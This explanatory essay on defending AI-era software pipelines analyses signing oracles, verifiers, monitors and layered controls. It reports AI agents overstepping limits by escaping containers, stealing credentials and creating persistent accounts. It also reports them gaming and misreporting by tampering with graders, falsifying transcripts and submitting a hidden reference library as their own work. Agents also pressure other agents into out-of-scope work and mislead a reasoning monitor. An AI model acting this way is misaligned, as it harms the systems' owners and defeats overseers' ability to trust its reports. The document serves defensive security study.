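1. The signer creates a key pair and gives the attacker the public key.
2. The attacker chooses messages m₁, m₂, … , m_q and receives a valid signature on each.
3. The attacker outputs a new message m* with a signature s*.

> The attacker wins if s* is valid for m* and m* is not one of m₁, … , m_q.

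A signature scheme is secure if no practical attacker has more than a negligible chance of forging a signature. Liu and Yu assume a slightly stronger version of this property in their design for runtime signing. But the definition lets the attacker request signatures on messages it chooses, and those signatures don't count as forgeries. If the agent can get the signer to sign the message it wants, the proof of security offers no protection.

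Whether this does harm depends on what the signature is supposed to mean. Suppose a verifier takes a signature on message m as evidence for a claim C(m). This is sound only if:

> the signer agrees to sign m ⇒ C(m) is true

A timestamping service signs whatever anyone sends it. Its signature means that the data existed by the stated time, which is true of everything it signs, so an attacker gains little by getting it to sign something. The supplier's runtime also signs everything it releases, so the statement "the supplier released this" remains true. The package proxy was dangerous because its signature meant "the holder is an administrator", and it gave that signature to an agent that wasn't one.

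An oracle is still usually better for the defender than a stolen key, because a separate signing service keeps a list of what it signed, while the supplier has no list of what an agent signs with a stolen key. If an agent requested ten signatures a minute from the service for three hours before the supplier cut it off, the supplier would have a list of 1,800 signatures to review.

That advantage can disappear when the oracle signs credentials. OpenAI's agents used their administrator credential to create a permanent account on the proxy, and cancelling the credential wouldn't have removed the account.

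The supplier can make a signing oracle less useful to the agent by having the signer check more before it signs. For example, a build platform can record the source commit itself instead of accepting a value from the build. The agent then has to tamper with what the signer checks as well as request a signature.

### Feeding the signer false information

On 9 July an agent replaced a trusted software image in the package proxy's cache with its own, under the same name. OpenAI found no evidence that any machine ran the substitute.

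A consumer who checked the image's digest against a signature made before the swap would have noticed the change. If the signing happens after a swap, as it did at TanStack, the signature covers the attacker's version and makes it look legitimate.

Hashing the model in memory at the loading stage defeats an agent that swaps files on the disk. No comparable defense is possible at generation, because the runtime can hash everything the model reads but can't distinguish an honest bug report from a hostile one.

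Records of what agents did are vulnerable too. METR found transcripts falsified with a technique for running one command while the transcript showed another. OpenAI reports that none of the attempts it observed affected the logs its graders and monitors use. These statements could both be true if those logs are different from the records METR received.

A second log outside the runtime's control could expose the difference. But OpenAI's agents had already broken out of their containers, so the second log would have to be on a machine they couldn't reach even after escaping.

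### Corrupting the verifier

OpenAI's agents also attacked the programs that judged them. Some injected malicious code into an automated grader's container. The agents that changed evaluation settings on 19 July tampered with the same stage of the process.

In Anthropic's PyPI incident, Claude gained access to a consumer's systems through the consumer's own malware check. One of the 15 systems that ran Claude's package belonged to a security company, whose scanner routinely installs new packages to look for malware. Anthropic believes the scanner treated PyPI packages as safe to install. Code hidden in the package took the company's credentials, and Claude used them to get further into the company's systems. The scanner should have run each package on a disposable machine with no credentials on it.

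None of the six insertion points blocks this route by itself. Signatures help in one respect, because many consumers can verify the same signature separately. To deceive the bank's verifier, an agent at the supplier has to break into the bank, and it has to do the same for every other customer.

The AISI results make that barrier look lower than it did a year ago. A verifier on another machine in the same company network was never completely safe, and an agent may now be able to reach it for a few hundred dollars. The verifier therefore needs to run on a machine with almost no network access and accept as few kinds of input as possible. Limiting inputs favours simple checks, such as comparing two digests, which takes a few lines of code. A program that appraises hardware quotes has to handle certificates, version numbers and several manufacturers' formats.

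Even a well-protected verifier can have blind spots. Vuksan, whose company sells package inspection, describes malicious models on Hugging Face packed in a type of archive that the hub's scanner, though working as designed, couldn't open.

### Misleading the approver

Anthropic tested whether its monitors would have caught its models' attacks. One monitor, which reads a model's reasoning afterwards for signs of sabotage or recklessness, would have missed the PyPI attack because Claude's repeated statements that it was in a simulation persuaded the monitor too. Claude apparently wasn't trying to deceive anyone, so an agent that was could presumably mislead this kind of monitor more effectively.

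Attackers already write for AI coding assistants. Vuksan describes a campaign in which the documentation for malicious packages was more convincing to these assistants than to people. A coding agent added one of the packages to a cryptocurrency trading project. Vuksan's company links the campaign to North Korea.

METR found that some agents in the July attack also recruited others. They looked for agents that had little time left and talked them into experiments that would probably ruin the recruits' own tasks but help the group, sometimes applying considerable pressure. More than 90% of the 533 agents active on the message board before the attack quickly joined in, despite recognising that it was out of scope. A supplier that has one agent approve another's patch should expect some persuasion of this kind.

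An agent can't persuade a program that compares hashes or checks a proof, so signature checks and formal proofs resist this route once somebody has chosen the rules. Reviews and action approvals are the most exposed. The Bybit theft showed that keeping a key safe doesn't protect an approval if the attacker controls what the approver sees.

### The insertion points side by side

The table summarizes the results for all six stages. Cells marked "agents" are based on an observed attack by AI agents, and cells marked "people" on an observed attack by human criminals. Cells marked "experiment" are based on a weakness that researchers demonstrated. Unmarked cells are based on reasoning. Some of the observed attacks targeted other kinds of systems with the same weakness.

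| Insertion point | What the check proves | Who must be trusted | What the agent must reach | Is trust removed or moved? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model packaging: the developer signs the files | These are the files the signer released | The developer, its login provider and the signing service | The developer's login, or the training data *(experiment)* | Removed from the hub and the network |
| Loading: the server measures what it starts | The server loaded these files | The security chip, the first code to run, the runtime and the reference values | A flaw in the runtime, or the reference values | Moved from the server's administrator to the chip maker and verifier |
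| Generation: the runtime signs | This company released these bytes | The runtime, its key and the registry of companies | The key *(agents)*, or any text the model reads *(experiment)* | Moved from the agent to the runtime |
| Generation: a TEE signs | The expected program produced this answer | The chip makers, the program and the data centre | A flaw in the chip *(experiment)*, or the machine itself *(experiment)* | Moved from the operator to the chip makers |
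| Output packaging: build provenance | This workflow built the package from this source | The build platform and, below Level 3, all code that runs in the build | A shared cache or a publishing token *(people)* | Moved from the developer to the platform |
| Acceptance: rebuild the package | The package matches its source | The rebuilders' compiler and libraries | The source, or a compiler they all use | Removed from the original builder |
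| Acceptance: check a formal proof | The program meets its specification | The proof checker and whoever wrote the specification | The specification | Removed from the program's author, moved to the specification's author |
| Acceptance: test and review | The tests passed and the reviewer found no harm | The tests, the test machine and the reviewer | The test machine *(agents)*, or the reviewer's judgement *(experiment)* | Moved from the producer to the reviewer |
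| Action: approve an exact request | This person approved this exact action | The gate, the approval device and the approver | What the approver sees *(people)* | Moved from the agent to the approver |

Only a few measures remove the need to trust someone. A signature removes the need to trust anyone who only carries the file, and some content checks remove the need to trust whoever made it. Other measures shift trust from one party to another, which helps only if the new party is harder for the agent to compromise.

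The markings depend as much on which checks agents have tried to break as on which checks are strong. No agent in these incidents broke a TEE or defeated an approval device, but they may not have needed to. OpenAI's agents began with shared and exposed credentials, and Anthropic's models got in through weak passwords and services that required no login. An agent that faced only well-built defences would have more reason to attack the hardware, and researchers have already shown that software alone can extract attestation secrets from one family of AMD processors.

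### When several checks fail together

OpenAI's main recommendation after the July attack was to protect each system with several overlapping, independent controls, so that agents have to defeat all of them. How much this helps depends on what the controls have in common.

Suppose three verifiers each have a 10% chance of accepting a malicious patch. If their mistakes are independent, the chance that all three accept it is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1, or 0.1%. Now suppose there is also a 5% chance that the patch exploits a flaw they share. With c for the chance of a shared failure, p for the chance that each verifier fails separately and n for the number of verifiers:

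> chance that all accept = c + (1 − c) × pⁿ

For three verifiers this is about 5.1%, roughly 50 times higher than before, and with ten it is still 5%. Verifiers beyond the first few barely lower it, so the bank would do better to find the shared flaw.

The formula also treats c as a matter of chance, but a capable agent will search for a shared flaw, since finding one defeats every verifier.

Separately written programs can share flaws too. In a 1986 experiment by John Knight and Nancy Leveson, 27 programs written independently to the same specification failed on the same inputs much more often than they would have by chance. The programmers found the same parts of the problem difficult. Copies of one AI model have far more in common than those programmers did.

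Verifiers can also share something other than software. Bybit's signers had separate keys and computers but relied on the same web page. OpenAI's test agents used the same credential for the package proxy, so all of them could exploit the proxy's flaw. Anthropic's monitor and the model it was judging had read the same misleading account of the situation.

But two checks that share a component can still be independent, depending on the attack. Independent rebuilders often share a compiler, yet they still resist a poisoned cache at the original builder, as SLSA explains.

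Anthropic reports that its new live monitors reliably catch the behaviour in its incidents, and that the classifiers guarding one of its public models would have blocked the three main incidents. The monitor that failed also came from Anthropic, which suggests that checks from the same company don't always fail together. It is therefore useful for the bank to ask whether a single flaw, stolen login or persuasive paragraph could defeat both checks in any pair.

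### Checking the content when the producer is compromised

If an agent controls every machine at the supplier, it can sign anything in the supplier's name, so the bank can learn very little from provenance. The bank can still rely on a valid formal proof, whoever submitted it, and on a match between the delivered package and one the bank rebuilt from reviewed source on its own machines.

The security company's scanner shows one way this can go wrong, because it ran the content it was checking next to its own credentials. A content check protects the bank from a compromised producer only if the content can't compromise the checker.

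The check also needs a sound reference, which was missing in the experiment with signed poisoned packs.

OpenAI describes a less obvious failure from training. It asked an agent to recreate a software library without seeing the original. The agent could send test inputs to a hidden copy and compare the outputs with those of its own version. The agent found a way to reach the hidden copy and submitted that copy as its own work, and the training process rewarded it.

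The agent submitted a working library, and the content check was right about what it did. But OpenAI wanted to know whether the agent could write the library itself, which depends on how the submission was produced. The flags had the same weakness, because an agent could produce the right string without breaking into anything.

A bank that only needs a working library might not care who wrote it. But if the code belongs to somebody else, or if the bank is using the test to decide how far to trust the agent, it needs evidence of how the work was done, which provenance supplies.

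Such evidence can also change behaviour. METR found that the agents didn't simply submit the flags they had computed, because they expected the grader to read their transcripts and disqualify them. Instead, they put great effort into faking a legitimate break-in. OpenAI hadn't set up that check. The agents' mistaken belief kept them from cheating in one simple way, but it also gave them a reason to learn how to falsify transcripts and to attack Hugging Face for clues about the grader.

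### If signatures could be forged

Almost every signature check in the pipeline assumes that nobody can produce a valid signature without using the key, and AI systems have begun to test this assumption. If it failed for a widely used algorithm, an agent could skip all five routes and use its own computer to sign models, outputs, hardware quotes and payment approvals at every stage that used the algorithm.

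HAWK was a candidate for a US standard for digital signatures that can resist quantum computers, and had survived two years of expert review. On 28 July 2026 Anthropic published *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude*, which describes an attack that effectively halves HAWK's key strength. Claude Mythos Preview, working with one researcher, found the attack in 60 hours at a cost of about $100,000. HAWK's designers withdrew the scheme the day after publication, according to PostQuantum.com's *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260* (2026).

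Key strength is measured in bits, and each bit doubles the work of breaking the key, so halving the strength cuts the work by far more than half. A key with 128 bits of strength takes about 2<sup>128</sup> operations to break. A key with 64 bits takes about 2<sup>64</sup>, or 18 quintillion, which a well-funded attacker could manage. No real signatures were at risk because nobody had deployed HAWK, but they would have been if the attack had come a few years after adoption.

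On 30 November Anthropic published four papers on lattice cryptography, the mathematical basis of several quantum-resistant standards. An internal Claude model found the results, and a computer has checked the proofs. The Record's *AI "encryption-breaking" discovery is not a threat, cryptographers say* (2026) explains that three of the papers support the security of some lattice systems and one contains a new attack. The attack is a quantum algorithm that solves certain structured lattice problems in quasi-polynomial time.

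Quasi-polynomial time grows much more slowly than exponential time as the problem gets larger, but it can still take too long at practical sizes. For example, an algorithm that takes n<sup>log₂ n</sup> steps needs 1,024<sup>10</sup>, or 2<sup>100</sup>, steps for a problem of size 1,024. That is far fewer than the 2<sup>1024</sup> steps needed by an exponential algorithm that takes 2<sup>n</sup>, but still too many to carry out. These numbers are illustrative and aren't estimates for Claude's algorithm.

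In the Cryptography Incident Review Group's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic's Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), a panel of cryptographers found that the attack doesn't break ML-DSA, the US lattice standard for signatures, or ML-KEM, the lattice standard for exchanging keys. The panel expects the attack to improve, but still advised organisations to keep moving to quantum-resistant algorithms. On 3 December the US standards agency, NIST, said it remained confident in its standards.

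That same week US officials urged a faster switch because of separate discoveries about cryptography now in use. They saw no "immediate and widespread threat", according to The Record, which reported that the British cybersecurity agency had confirmed the problem. The details are unpublished, so outsiders can't judge how serious the problem is.

The bank can't know which algorithm will fail next, so it needs to be able to replace any of them. Liu and Yu's design lets another algorithm replace the signature or hash algorithm if it has the same security properties and the signed data keeps its purpose label and unambiguous format. The supplier would have to issue new keys and the bank would have to update its verifier, but the protocol would stay the same.

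Making the signature algorithm replaceable can create a weakness. If the bank's verifier accepts both the old and the new algorithm, an agent that can forge the old kind of signature will use that one. The record may name its own algorithm, but the verifier has to decide which algorithms to accept and promptly stop accepting the old one. As with Secure Boot, operators may put this off because some machines still depend on the old algorithm.

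For its most important records, the bank could require two signatures based on unrelated mathematics, such as ML-DSA and SLH-DSA, so that an agent would have to break both. SLH-DSA is also a US standard and depends only on hash functions. Requiring both signatures would add little overhead to a model release but more to a runtime that signs every tool call. Ed25519, the algorithm in Liu and Yu's prototype, produces 64-byte signatures, while the smallest ML-DSA signature is 2,420 bytes and the smallest SLH-DSA signature is 7,856 bytes.

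Hardware is the hardest part to change. A server may have its first verification key, or a hash of it, fused into a chip along with code that supports only one algorithm. If that algorithm is broken, the owner may have to replace the machine. Before buying a server, the bank should ask which algorithms its boot chain and attestation keys use.

Once an agent can forge an algorithm's signatures, it can put last year's date on a new forgery, so old signatures made with that algorithm can't be trusted either. The bank could keep its own list of the digests of everything it has accepted, in storage its agents can't write to. It could then recognise a genuine old package by its digest, even after its signature had become worthless.
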